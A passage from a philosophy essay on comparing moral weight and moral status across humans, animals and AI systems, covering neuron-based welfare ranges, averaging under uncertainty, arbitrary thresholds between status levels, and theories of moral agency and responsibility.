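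Some comparisons survive both rules. If a third system had evidence at least as strong as Y's on all five dimensions, neither rule would put it below Y. It would stand to Y as A and B stand to C in the earlier example. Mikeda concedes that neither rule is fully formalised, that the thresholds are provisional, and that a proper formula would have to give more weight to some dimensions, above all to valence. (Where such thresholds should lie is a separate problem.)

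Developers can also use part of the scheme without combining the dimensions. Mikeda attaches duties to each one. Strong evidence of self-narrative is a reason not to erase a system's memory arbitrarily, and strong evidence of valence is a reason to minimise states it might find unpleasant. A developer deciding whether to wipe a system's memory can consider the evidence of self-narrative, and whether the system may be conscious at all, without ranking it against other systems.

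### The same order, very different ratios

Suppose now that we agree on a single property, so that there is nothing to weigh against anything else. Let it be the number of neurons, and suppose that a certain animal has one for every 400 of a human's. To turn this into a weight, we raise 1/400 to some power:

weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)^exponent

An exponent of 1 makes weight proportional to neurons. With a smaller exponent, each additional neuron adds less than the one before.

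| Exponent | Animal's weight | Animals that equal one human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.188 | about 0.32 | about 3 |

The human comes first in every row, and if we added more species, any positive exponent would rank them in the same order. But the animal's weight in the last row is about 130 times its weight in the first. An exponent of 0 would make every species equal. Someone who accepts Dawkins's suggestion that simpler animals need stronger pain signals might choose a negative exponent, which would reverse the order.

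The exponent 0.188 comes from a reader of Fischer's book, who found that it fits the book's welfare ranges well. The fit doesn't show that neurons determine how much an animal can feel, because animals with more neurons may also have more of the traits that the project counted. Anything else that increases with neuron number, such as body size, might fit too. So we can't use the book's estimates to settle the exponent, since they also depend on how its contributors chose to count.

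Rethink Priorities recommends combining neuron counts with other measures in an overall weighted score. That is sensible if no measure is reliable alone, but the result depends on how we combine them. Suppose we give equal credence to the top and bottom rows of the table. The ordinary average of 0.0025 and 0.32 is about 0.16, almost six times their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 0.028.

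### Averages that depend on the unit

Another problem with ordinary averages is that they depend on whether the human or the animal is the unit. Suppose an animal's weight is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1, with a human at 1. The average is 0.505. If the animal is the unit instead, a human is equally likely to be worth 100 animals or one, and the average is 50.5. That makes the animal worth 1/50.5 of a human, or about 0.02. Changing the unit has reduced the animal's weight by a factor of about 25, with no new information about the animal.

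This is called the two-envelope problem, after a puzzle about money. One envelope holds twice as much as another, and you pick one without looking inside. The other holds either half as much as yours or double, so on average it seems to hold 1.25 times as much, which suggests you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you would then have to swap back.

On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik applies the puzzle to two elephants and a human who are all about to be in pain. One button spares the human and another spares both elephants. Tomasik assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter of a human's neurons, and gives even odds to the view that moral weight is proportional to neurons and the view that every individual counts equally. Which button we should press then depends on the unit we use. Measured in humans, sparing the elephants is worth either 0.5 or 2, which averages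 1.25, so we should spare the elephants. Measured in pairs of elephants, sparing the human is also worth either 0.5 or 2, so we should spare the human.

Tomasik thinks we can solve the problem when we are unsure only about facts. Suppose we know that a burn causes a human 100 units of pain, and that it causes the animal either 1 unit or 100 with equal probability. The animal's expected pain is 50.5 units, so the correct ratio of animal to human pain is 0.505. The figure of 0.02 was wrong because it treated the animal's pain as fixed, when that was the amount we were unsure about. If we knew instead that the animal felt 1 unit, and were unsure whether the human felt 1 or 100, the correct ratio would be 0.02.

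Defenders of the Moral Weight Project say that the pain we know is our own. A new count of human neurons wouldn't change how much a toothache hurts, so they hold the human figure at 1 and let the animals' figures vary. They also point out that the project assumes a single moral theory, hedonism, and that its only uncertainty is about how traits relate to feelings, which is a question of fact.

This is a good reply for humans, but an elephant that could reason as well as we do would know its own pain best. It would hold the elephant's figure fixed and conclude that humans probably count for more than we had thought. The human and the elephant could agree about every experiment and still reach different ratios. Arguably, they have different evidence, since each has felt only one kind of pain. The visitor from another planet, who has felt neither, would need some independent idea of how intense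 each was likely to be before taking any average.

Moral uncertainty is harder. Suppose we know that a human and an animal are in equal pain, but are unsure whether the animal's moral status is 1, as Singer would say, or 0.01, as some hierarchist might. Learning more about their pain would not settle this. If we give the two views equal credence, the animal's average status relative to a human's depends on whether the hierarchist thinks that animals matter less than Singer believes or that humans matter more. The average is 0.505 if the two theories agree about how much humans matter, and about 0.02 if they agree about animals.

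Tomasik argues that nothing in the theories settles this. The numbers in a utilitarian theory determine which trade-offs to make, and multiplying them all by 1,000 leaves those trade-offs unchanged. But it changes the average across theories. In the elephant case, if we average the theories as first stated, sparing the human scores 1 and sparing the elephants scores 1.25. If we first multiply the neuron theory's numbers by 1,000, sparing the human scores 500.5 and sparing the elephants scores 251.

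His alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has a faction, and the factions bargain over how to spend the available money. A donor could use this to decide how to spend, but it doesn't produce a ratio. In the formula value = s × w, we can sometimes average our estimates of welfare (w), but we have no agreed way to average rival views about status (s). Even if moral realism is correct and one of the theories is true, we still need a common unit to average them while we are unsure which one it is.

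A geometric mean avoids the inconsistency, since for weights of 0.01 and 1 it gives 0.1 whichever unit we use. But it can still lead to the wrong choice. If we are sure of the human's pain and unsure only about the animal's, sparing five animals prevents on average about 2.5 times as much pain as sparing the human. Someone who used 0.1 would value the five animals at only half a human and spare the human instead. The geometric mean is also zero if there is any chance that the animal feels nothing.

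### What the experiments measure

So far we have taken the property and the measurements as given. For intensity of feeling, we also have to ask whether the usual experiments measure the right thing.

Evaluative acuity is Birch and colleagues' term for an animal's sensitivity to small differences in how good or bad things are. The rats that traded warmth for sugar showed some of it. An animal's welfare range depends instead on how intense its best and worst feelings are. We may not be able to infer how bad an animal's worst pain is from the number of levels of pain it can distinguish, just as we can't infer a ruler's length from the number of marks on it. Some writers call this the acuity problem.

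Suppose an animal has two levels of pain, with intensities of 1 and 2, and would benefit from distinguishing three kinds of danger. Evolution could add a level of 1.5 between the existing two, or a level of 3 above them. Either change would let the animal make finer choices, and an experiment on those choices might give the same result for both, even though only the second would make the animal's worst pain worse.

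Acuity and range may be connected. Extreme pain can distract an animal from other dangers, so natural selection might favour pains no worse than necessary, and an animal that makes only crude choices may have little use for extreme pain. But an animal about to starve may lose nothing if hunger overrides every other concern. Even if acuity and range rise together, nobody knows whether doubling acuity doubles range or increases it by a tenth. This affects the order as well as the ratios, because an animal with a few very intense levels of pain would have a wider range than one with many mild levels, although it would probably do worse on tests of decision-making.

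Comparing the signs of distress directly runs into the underdetermination described earlier, and an example, again with invented numbers, shows how much can depend on it. Suppose researchers combine heart rate, hormones and behaviour into a stress score. Across all their tests, a hen scores from 0 to 40 and a pig from 0 to 160. On the lorry to the slaughterhouse, the hen scores 30 and the pig 80.

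If both animals can suffer equally badly but show it differently, the hen is at 75% of her maximum and the pig at 50%, so the hen is suffering 1.5 times as much. If equal scores instead mean equal suffering, the pig is suffering about 2.7 times as much as the hen and has four times her capacity to suffer. The data fit both assumptions, so they don't show which animal is worse off.

Biology can make one assumption more reasonable than the other. The parts of the brain that produce feelings seem to share a common origin across mammals, which is some reason to expect similar capacities in a pig and a cow. Behaviour is a less reliable guide across species. Prey animals often keep quiet when hurt to avoid attracting predators, and urinating in a new place signals fear in rats but marks territory in mice. If several signs with independent causes all show the pig reacting more strongly than the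 cow, it is more likely that she feels more. These arguments work best for closely related animals. They are little help in comparing a lion with a lungfish, or a pig with a black soldier fly, though donors most want numbers for the widest comparisons.

### The case for rough numbers

Rethink Priorities argues that donors and researchers who work on some species and not others are often making an implicit judgment about the species' comparative value, even if they prefer not to give numbers. Suppose the same sum could spare either one human or 1,000 hens an equal share of the worst pain each can feel. A donor who picks the human, and whose only aim is to prevent as much suffering as possible, is treating a hen's welfare range as less than a thousandth of a human's. Large policy analyses almost always leave out effects on animals, which gives those effects a weight of zero.

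The reply is right about that donor, but not about every donor. Another might pick the human because of a promise or a special duty to fellow citizens, or because she doubts that the hen charity works, and then her choice doesn't imply any weight. Even the first donor's choice implies only an upper limit, so the weight could be 0.0009 or zero. An implied weight also isn't evidence that an explicit one is any good, since even a choice made by tossing a coin would imply a weight.

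Writing the number down makes it easier to criticise. Because the Moral Weight Project graded its traits one by one, its team could see that it had held pigs to a stricter standard than bees. Two people who think hens matter "a fair amount" may never discover that one means 0.3 and the other 0.003. Rethink Priorities also planned to include a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when an assumption changes, and so shows where more research would be most useful.

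Suppose, for example, that we can spare either one human or 100 of the animals with a 400th as many neurons, and that the weights add up. Under the neuron formula, the two options are equal at an exponent of about 0.77. People who favour 0.2 and 0.6 disagree about the animal's weight by a factor of 11, but both would spare the animals, so further argument between them wouldn't affect this decision. Someone who favours 0.9 would spare the human, so argument with them could affect it.

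Rough numbers do harm mainly when they are reported without error bars. When the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or a hundred, a third decimal place adds no information, and giving a range would be more honest.

### What each decision requires

Many decisions don't require a ratio, and some don't even require an order.

| Decision | What we need to know |
|---|---|
| Whether to forbid torturing cats | That cats have moral standing |
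| Whether to avoid erasing an AI system's memory | How the system does on the relevant dimensions |
| Who gets the only painkiller, when a human and a frog are in equal pain | Whether the human has higher moral status |
| Whether to use mice or an equal number of fish in a painful experiment | Which would be harmed more, and whether their status differs |
| Whether to eat beef or chicken, when a cow provides far more meat | Whether the ratio is above or below a certain figure |
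| How to divide a budget between species | The ratio, along with costs and results |

A rough ratio can be enough to decide the beef case. Suppose that one cow provides as much meat as 100 chickens, and that their lives are equally long and equally bad for their kind. Switching from beef to chicken then reduces total harm only if a cow counts for more than 100 chickens. Someone confident that a cow counts for less than 10 chickens can decide without knowing whether the ratio is 2 or 8.

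Estimating the total welfare of whole populations requires much more precise welfare ranges. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, estimates the yearly welfare of groups that include humans, farmed hens and shrimps, wild birds, and soil mites and nematodes. He multiplies the size of each population by the species' welfare range and by how well an average animal's life goes compared with a fully happy one. Because he multiplies, any error in the welfare range changes the total in proportion, so a range that is 130 times too high makes the total 130 times too high.

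An imprecise ratio is sometimes enough to decide between two groups, depending on their sizes. Suppose the exponent for the animal with a 400th of a human's neurons is 1, 0.5 or 0.188, but nobody knows which. Under all three exponents, three of these animals count for less than one human, and 500 count for more. With 4 to 399 animals, the answer depends on the exponent, so a donor has to decide which one to believe.

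## Where the levels are divided, and whether the lines are arbitrary

A donor who sorts animals into a few levels of moral status only has to know which level each animal belongs to, because all animals on a level count equally. She doesn't need a formula that turns every small difference between animals into a difference in moral weight. But sentience, autonomy and most other properties that confer moral status come in degrees, so someone has to set a threshold, the degree of the property at which a level begins.

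If autonomy were scored from 0 to 10 and full moral status started at 5, an animal that scored 5.0 would have full status and one that scored 4.9 would not. It is hard to see how a tenth of a point could matter so much. Lowering the line to 4.9 would only raise the same problem for an animal at 4.8. The arbitrariness objection is that any such threshold gives different statuses to entities that differ only slightly in the relevant property, and nothing explains the difference in status.

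Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer examine the objection in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. Even if everyone agreed on autonomy, and agreed that all who have enough of it are equal, someone would still have to explain why "enough" means 5. Floris and Timmer distinguish this from the complaint that a theory has picked the wrong property, as Singer says of membership of the human species. It also differs from Arneson's question of why, in the society of tall aristocrats, extra height above six feet should make no difference.

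### Vague lines

Many philosophers reply that the line is only vague, and that vagueness is harmless. We can't say at exactly what height a man becomes tall, but a two-metre man is certainly tall. Allen Buchanan bases moral status on creatures' capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons. He accepts that the capacity has a "fuzzy lower boundary", but points out that we can still identify creatures that clearly have it.

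Floris and Timmer answer that vague lines and arbitrary lines are different. A line is arbitrary if nobody can justify putting it at 5 rather than 4 or 6. It is vague if there is no fact about which side some creatures are on, so that even knowing everything about them wouldn't settle the question. We can keep a theory whose line is merely vague and treat the doubtful creatures cautiously. Caution isn't enough if the line is arbitrary, because a great deal then depends on a line that nobody can justify.

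At best, the lines between levels are vague in the way the voting age is. Almost everyone agrees that 3 is too young and 30 too old, and we can probably narrow the choice to between 16 and 21. There are good reasons for putting the line in that range, and only the choice of 18 within it is arbitrary.

But a range has edges too. If creatures between 4 and 6 are doubtful cases, a creature at 4 is doubtful while one at 3.9 definitely lacks the status, and we can ask what explains that difference. Floris and Timmer also think the stakes are too high for vagueness. A 17-year-old who can't vote only has to wait a year, while a creature just below the line for moral status may lose its protection against being killed for someone else's benefit.

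The point about edges is weaker than it looks, because the edges can be vague too. That vagueness need not spread over the whole scale, as Floris and Timmer fear it would. We can't say exactly where borderline heights begin, but a man of 1.4 metres is still clearly not tall. The point about stakes is better. If creatures become autonomous gradually, we would expect their protection to increase gradually too, rather than all at once.

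McMahan partly allows for this by giving an intermediate status to creatures that are neither clearly above the line nor clearly below it. Ebert (2018) argues in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* that this doesn't solve the problem. The intermediate status replaces one line with two, each with nearly identical creatures on either side, although the step at each line is smaller.

### Freezing water and passing a test

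Another answer bases moral status on a property that a creature either has or lacks. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls bases human equality on the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls considers only whether they fall within a certain range. He calls this a "range property" and compares it to being inside a circle, where every point is equally inside, however near it is to the centre.

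Rawls's comparison to a circle explains how people with different abilities can share a property equally, but not why the circle is the size it is. If he had drawn it slightly smaller, some points near the edge would have been outside.

All-or-nothing properties often depend on graded ones, and we don't usually find that suspicious. Water can be more or less cold, but it is either frozen or not. Students can get any mark from 0 to 100, but they either pass or fail. Floris and Timmer point out that we can explain where the line falls in both cases. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius under normal pressure, rather than at 1 degree, because of a natural law, while the pass mark is a convention that the examiners chose.

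They think neither a law of nature nor a convention explains moral status. No known law turns a creature into a person when its autonomy reaches 5. A convention could put the line anywhere, including wherever it suited people prejudiced against disabled humans or other animals.

A line can also have a purpose, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, defend Rawls's range property on that basis. They think a threshold is principled if crossing it makes a difference to whatever justifies the status. In his later book *Political Liberalism*, Rawls describes society as a system of fair cooperation, and says citizens need his two capacities to the minimum degree required to take part in it. People must be able to understand and keep to fair terms to take part as citizens, but keeping to them unusually well doesn't make someone more of a citizen.

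The ability to cooperate explains the line better than a natural law or a bare convention does, but it only narrows the range of places where the line could fall, because cooperation also comes in degrees. A person who understands most agreements and keeps nearly all of them cooperates fairly well. The explanation also fits some kinds of moral status better than others. The ability to cooperate is a plausible reason for giving someone a citizen's rights, but not an obvious reason for giving more weight to her pain.

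We could look for an all-or-nothing property that doesn't depend on anything graded. Being alive may not qualify, because biologists explain life by a set of simpler abilities, and we have to choose which abilities to include. The philosopher Paul Taylor includes the ability to reproduce, which a mule lacks. Ebert tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness instead. If consciousness is all-or-nothing, this avoids the objection. But it would also give every conscious creature full and equal status, including frogs if they are conscious, so it can't be used to defend a line between persons and other conscious animals.

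### Any degree at all

Kagan rejects the question of where autonomy becomes sufficient for rights, because he finds a sharp cut-off unjustified. He thinks that any autonomy gives a creature some rights, and that more autonomy makes those rights stronger. The only remaining line is between some autonomy and none, which looks like a fact about minds. A creature that can't make choices has none for us to respect, even if it comes very close to making them.

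Floris and Timmer reply that we understand freezing much better than autonomy. To choose, a creature has to collect, understand and remember information, and each ability comes in degrees. Experiments can measure how much a creature remembers, but not how much memory a minimal choice requires. Kagan's broad notion of agency has the same difficulty. Brouwer and van der Deijl, who raised the thermostat example, add that moss grows away from the sun, and that some plants exchange information and act on it.

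How much this matters depends on how status rises with autonomy. If the two rise in proportion, a creature with hardly any autonomy has hardly any status, so a mistake about whether it has any autonomy matters little unless there are billions of such creatures. A mistake about one creature is serious only if even a trace of autonomy gives it full status. Arneson imagines a being that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once every ten years, and the goal is always lunch. If any degree of autonomy is enough for full status, that being has the same status as we do.

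Few people will accept this, but a proportional view has its own problem, called the problem of normal variation, because it ranks more autonomous adults above less autonomous ones. A curve that flattens towards the top makes the differences between adults very small but never removes them.

### A smaller step

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need lines and can't justify exactly where they put them. They propose to make less depend on the lines. Their "moderate discontinuity view" makes two claims:

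1. Creatures close to the line but on opposite sides of it differ only moderately in moral status.
2. If two creatures on opposite sides differ greatly, this is mainly because they are far from the line, not because the line is between them.

In their example, the line is at 5, a dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child is at 6 and an adult is at 10. On the "strong discontinuity view", the dolphin has a status of 4 and the child a status of 10. McMahan expresses this view by calling the threshold "not so much a line as a chasm". The mouse's figures and the two moderate columns in the table below are invented.

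| | Degree of the property | Strong view | Moderate view, persons equal | Moderate view, persons unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Young child | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The strong view makes the child and the adult equal and puts both far above the dolphin. Floris and Timmer object that the jump from 4 to 10 happens at a line that could just as well have been at 4, including the dolphin, or slightly above 6, excluding the child.

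Once we reduce the jump, they argue, no principled theory can hold both that persons are equal and that persons are greatly superior to other animals. If persons are equal, the adult has the same status as the child, whose status is only moderately higher than the dolphin's, so the adult's is only moderately higher too. If status keeps rising above the line, the adult can rank far above the dolphin, but then the adult also outranks the child. Since almost nobody will give up equality, they think we should give up great superiority. Minor human benefits such as entertainment or modest medical improvements would then not justify harming dolphins or apes, and protecting the animals' habitats could sometimes outweigh farming or tourism.

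The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to reduce the jump. If feeling pain, having preferences and having emotions each give a creature some status, an animal that has all three but can't judge what is valuable may have only slightly less status than a person who can. This leads to the same choice, because the animals just below the line are again close to persons.

### Whether equality rules out superiority

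The argument applies only to animals near the line. In the third column of the table, where persons are equal, the adult still has six times the status of the mouse, which many people would call great superiority. Floris and Timmer sometimes state their conclusion about nonhuman animals in general, but their argument concerns dolphins and apes.

The meaning of "moderate" is also unclear. Floris and Timmer suggest that a person's interests might count twice as much as a dolphin's on a moderate view, and significantly more than twice as much on a strong one. Their example of the strong view uses a ratio of 10 to 4, or 2.5. These numbers are only illustrations, but anyone who applies the view has to decide where a moderate difference ends and a great one begins, and we could ask why that line is at 2 and not at 2.1.

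A bigger problem is the word "close". Let status rise steeply just before the line, with no jump, and then stay level:

| Degree of the property | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral status | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Creatures at 4.99 and 5 now have almost the same status. The child and the adult are equal, and both have ten times the status of the dolphin. So equality and great superiority are compatible after all, unless a dolphin at 4 counts as close to a child at 6.

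Floris and Timmer could object that the steep part of the curve is as hard to explain as a jump. That seems right, because anyone who accepts this curve has to explain why one point of autonomy matters so much between 4 and 5 and not at all after that. But whether the curve is steep depends on how we number the scale. If our tests of autonomy give only an order, the dolphin's 4 means only that it ranks below the child and above the mouse, and we could change it to 1 without contradicting any evidence. The same rise would then look gentle. To say how far a creature is from the line, we need a scale on which equal gaps represent equal differences, and nobody has one for autonomy.

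A defender of the strong view might also appeal to a gap between persons and animals, but children probably fill it. If no creature scored between 4 and 6, every line in that gap would sort all creatures the same way, and nobody would have to defend 5 in particular. However, every adult was once an infant with very little autonomy, and presumably passed through those scores while growing up. To keep the gap, the defender would have to rank young children by something else, such as their potential.

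So Floris and Timmer haven't shown that equality and great superiority contradict each other, but anyone who believes in both has to explain why moral status rises so fast near the dolphin's level and then stops rising. The existing explanations address why it stops. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, appeals to the moral attitude that we owe to human beings as holders of moral status. Ian Carter thinks that respecting persons means looking only at their outward features as agents, without examining how capable each one is. Either idea might justify ignoring the differences between a child and an adult, but neither shows that a dolphin should have so much lower status than the child.

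### Kagan's broad levels

Kagan explains the lines in the same way as the equality of ordinary adults: moral rules have to suit the people who use them. He calls this approach "practical realism". In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he guesses that the best rules would contain perhaps four to six levels of status. We could easily invent a hundred, numbered 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, but then we would make many more mistakes about which animal belongs where. Kagan calls the result "limited hierarchy", and illustrates it with these levels:

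1. persons
2. the most intelligent animals, such as dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
3. dogs, pigs and parrots
4. rabbits, cows and squirrels
5. other birds, fish and reptiles
6. insects and spiders

We can't test every animal's mind, so we would usually assign an animal a level by its species or a broader group. Kagan compares this to the rule against harming innocent people. Breaking that rule would occasionally do more good than harm, but people are bad at recognising those occasions, so they do better to follow it. He also thinks most people would rank animals much too low if they had to estimate each one's capacities. Unmistakable cases would be exceptions. A snake that turned out to have the mind of a cat would move up, and a golden retriever that wrote poetry would count as a person.

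Kagan calls all this conjecture. The number of levels depends on what people can manage, which is partly an empirical question, and he says he knows too little about animals to draw the real divisions.

Floris and Timmer point out that Kagan's levels need thresholds, as any levels do. Kagan can reply that his thresholds resemble a pass mark, which examiners have a good reason to set even though 50 may do as well as 51. His thresholds are also less open to abuse than an ordinary convention, because people would have to adopt the rules that work best, not the ones they like. But which rules work best depends partly on people's motivation. Kagan expects this to raise the status of severely impaired humans. By the same reasoning, it could lower the status of pigs if people turned out to be unable to stop eating pork.

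Broad levels seem less misleading than a figure like 0.332, because they don't imply that small differences can be measured. But they remove some differences and exaggerate others. If one level covers statuses from 0.4 to 0.6 and counts as 0.5, and the next covers 0.6 to 0.8 and counts as 0.7, then animals at 0.41 and 0.59 become equal, while animals at 0.59 and 0.61 end up 0.2 apart.

Kagan is right that fewer levels mean fewer mistakes about where an animal belongs, but the mistakes can be bigger. Suppose animals are spread evenly along the scale and our estimates are off by anything up to 0.05 in either direction. We will misplace an animal about 90% of the time with levels 0.01 wide, and only about 12% of the time with levels 0.2 wide. But the average error in the status we give it will be about 0.025 with the narrow levels and about 0.054 with the broad ones. This assumes that people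 estimate equally well under both systems, and Kagan could reply that they would do worse if the rules required finer judgments.

He could also deny that animals have a more exact status than the levels give them. According to his book, some moral theories imply that the few levels are the literal truth, and others that they are a useful fiction. If they are a fiction, they leave out information, and anyone who has better measurements should use those measurements when a lot is at stake. If they are the truth, they leave nothing out, but an animal's status then depends partly on how well humans can tell animals apart. The visitor from another planet, if she were a better judge of minds, might correctly use twenty levels and rank squirrels above rabbits, even though the two are equal for us. Everyone could still agree about which rules humans and the visitor should each follow, so this isn't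 relativism. But a defender of the ranking could no longer say that it depends only on the animals' properties.

Even a broad level can easily suggest more knowledge than we have. Chickens, for example, are among the "other birds" on Kagan's list, on the same level as fish and two levels below pigs. Later in the essay, he describes the hierarchy that common sense might accept, in which chickens share a level with rabbits, above fish. The Moral Weight Project's later estimates of welfare range (which isn't the same thing as status) put them close to pigs and well above carp. It would be more accurate to place chickens somewhere from the third level to the fifth.

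### How much sentience a person needs

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar run into the same problem with AI. They argue that a system with no feelings could in principle be a person if it had Rawls's two capacities, although they don't think any current system has them. Critics could avoid this conclusion by also requiring persons to be sentient, but they would have to say how sentient a person must be.

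If any degree of sentience is enough, a small upgrade could have enormous consequences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine a system that already has both capacities and then becomes about as sentient as a shrimp. The upgrade would take it from the moral status of a chair to full and equal membership in society, which they find wildly disproportionate.

The example doesn't settle the matter, because when a result depends on several conditions, the last one to be met can be small. The final digit opens a combination lock even though it is no more important than the others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore need their further claim that sentience adds nothing to what makes someone a person. They argue that a system could keep to fair terms and pursue its own aims without feeling anything. Brouwer and van der Deijl would reply that nothing matters to such a system, since caring about something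 involves experience. If so, even a slight first feeling is a large change, because the system then cares about something for the first time.

Critics could instead require roughly as much sentience as humans have. A system with the sentience of an otter or a dolphin might then suffer badly and still have no claim to a citizen's rights, however well it cooperated. We might owe it humane treatment for other reasons, as we owe it to animals. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this line would be arbitrary wherever the critics put it, because a little more sentience doesn't make anyone better able to cooperate.

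The remaining option is to let rights increase with sentience, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say would amount to a caste system. A person with partial anhedonia, who feels pleasure and pain only faintly, would have fewer rights than her neighbours, and a system that felt more than we do would have more rights than we do. The state would also have to find out how much each citizen feels. No agreed test exists, and they think it would be insulting to make anyone take one.

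They aim these objections at degrees of citizenship among beings who can all cooperate, so the objections don't rule out degrees of status among frogs and trout. Their own threshold also has hard cases. They admit that young children and people with severe intellectual disabilities are difficult for Rawls. He counts children because they can develop the two capacities, but he says little about people who can't. By Floris and Timmer's reasoning, someone who falls just short of the minimum for cooperation should have almost the same claims as someone who just meets it.

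A society can also refuse to grade citizens by how much they feel and still measure their feelings for other purposes. If a person with anhedonia and her neighbour have the same injury and there is only one dose of painkiller, a doctor may reasonably give it to the neighbour, who is in more pain, but that doesn't mean the neighbour should get an extra vote.

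## Ranking entities by the responsibility they bear

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the full status of a person to anyone who can understand and keep to fair terms of cooperation. Such an entity can usually also answer for breaking those terms. The same abilities might therefore support a different ranking, by the responsibility an entity bears, meaning what it can itself answer for.

Suppose sheep wander onto a road because someone or something opened a farm gate. It might have been the farmer, her three-year-old son, a goat, or an electronic latch with faulty software. Most people would blame the farmer if she did it, but would hardly blame the boy or the goat. They might say the latch was at fault, but they would expect its manufacturer to pay for the damage.

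### Control and understanding

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, a person or group is morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. Brey (2014) finds three features in most definitions of a moral agent: it can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect it to follow moral standards, and it is accountable for the consequences of its actions. Only the first is an ability, so a ranking meant to explain why some entities are accountable has to start with that ability.

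The usual conditions for responsibility are control over the act and understanding of its moral significance. The farmer had no control if a gust of wind tore the gate from her hands. She didn't understand what she was doing if she had good reason to think the field was empty.

Both conditions come in degrees. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, cites Justin Coates and Philip Swenson, who measure responsibility by how well someone recognises reasons and how well they act on them. On understanding, he quotes DeGrazia, who thinks a being is responsible for actions where it can grasp a rule, roughly what the rule is for, and what happens if someone breaks it. The farmer's son may understand why he shouldn't hit his sister but not why gates have to stay shut. At ten he will understand both. We can therefore rank one child at different ages, but if two creatures each understand rules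 that the other doesn't, neither ranks above the other.

Free will may not come in degrees. If responsibility requires free will and nobody has it, nobody is responsible and there is nothing to rank. The ranking may also differ for praise and blame. Some philosophers think we can blame someone only if she could have acted otherwise, but can praise her just for acting for the right reasons. On that view, an animal that couldn't help being kind might rank above a stone for praise but equal to it for blame.

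### Moor's four kinds of agent

The philosopher James Moor proposed a classification that looks like a ranking. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes these agents:

| Kind | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or security into it | A cash machine that limits withdrawals |
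| Explicit ethical agent | It can process ethical information and resolve conflicts between principles | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
| Full ethical agent | It also has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

However, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, says that one agent can belong to several of these kinds, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The first kind also depends on circumstances. Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits and does good until 2000 but harm afterwards, although its code has not changed.

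The list doesn't rank agents by responsibility, because only full ethical agents seem to have any. Moor says robots of the other kinds would have no rights. We could hold them "causally responsible" for what they did and then repair or reprogram them.

Such a robot could still be very good at ethics. Moor sees no reason it would need consciousness, since a chess program plays well without it. He would test robots by asking them to justify their decisions, and he expects they might do well in some situations and badly in others. A robot might make better decisions than human officials, for example by distributing aid more fairly after a hurricane, but we could still blame only the officials.

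Véliz, in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms can't be accountable, mainly because they aren't sentient and so lack moral understanding. She and Moor could agree that nobody should blame the aid robot, but they would disagree about whether it acts from an understanding of ethics, as Moor thinks an explicit ethical agent might. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further, arguing that Moor's weaker agents aren't agents at all. If so, only one of the four kinds of entity in the table is an agent, and the rest are objects that affect people.

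### Agency at a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid questions about consciousness by separating moral agency from responsibility. They think something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, as long as it meets three conditions:

- It is interactive, so it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- It is autonomous, so it can also change its state without a stimulus. (This is much less than setting one's own goals by reasoning, which is what autonomy has meant until now.)
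- It is adaptable, so it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets the three conditions for agency depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features we choose to describe. The farmer sees a latch that opens for her card, locks at nine by its own clock, and starts locking earlier after she has corrected it a few times. At her level of abstraction, the latch meets all three conditions. The engineer who wrote the software sees a rule that updates a stored time but never changes itself, so at that level the latch isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

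The farmer and the engineer needn't disagree about anything, because each would give the other's answer if they used the other's description. The account therefore passes the earlier test for relativism, since changing only the judge doesn't change the answer. But somebody has to choose the level of description, and examining the latch more closely won't settle which one to use. We can't always pick the most detailed level either, because a complete description of a human brain might also show nothing but fixed rules.

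Floridi and Sanders then set a threshold on what we can observe about an agent. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold for a gate latch is that it never opens while sheep are in the field. A latch that fails once in ten years and one that fails every night are both evil by this definition. We could rank them by how often they fail, but that would rank their reliability rather than their responsibility.

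The account also covers animals and organisations. The goat probably qualifies as a moral agent, and so does the company if it changes its procedures after complaints. But Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave responsibility out, so we can't use their conditions to decide which agent bears more of it.

### Animals that act for moral reasons

On a busy road in Chile, a car hit a dog and left it unconscious. Another dog ran through the traffic and dragged it to safety. Mark Rowlands, in his book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, argues that such an animal may be acting for a moral reason even though it isn't responsible for what it does. In Delon's reconstruction, the argument goes roughly like this:

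1. A "moral subject" is a creature that moral considerations motivate to act.
2. Those considerations can take the form of emotions.
3. An emotion is a moral one if some moral claim has to be true for the emotion to be appropriate. Distress at another dog's injury, for example, is appropriate only if the injury is bad.
4. Some animals have emotions like this and act on them.
5. So some animals are moral subjects.

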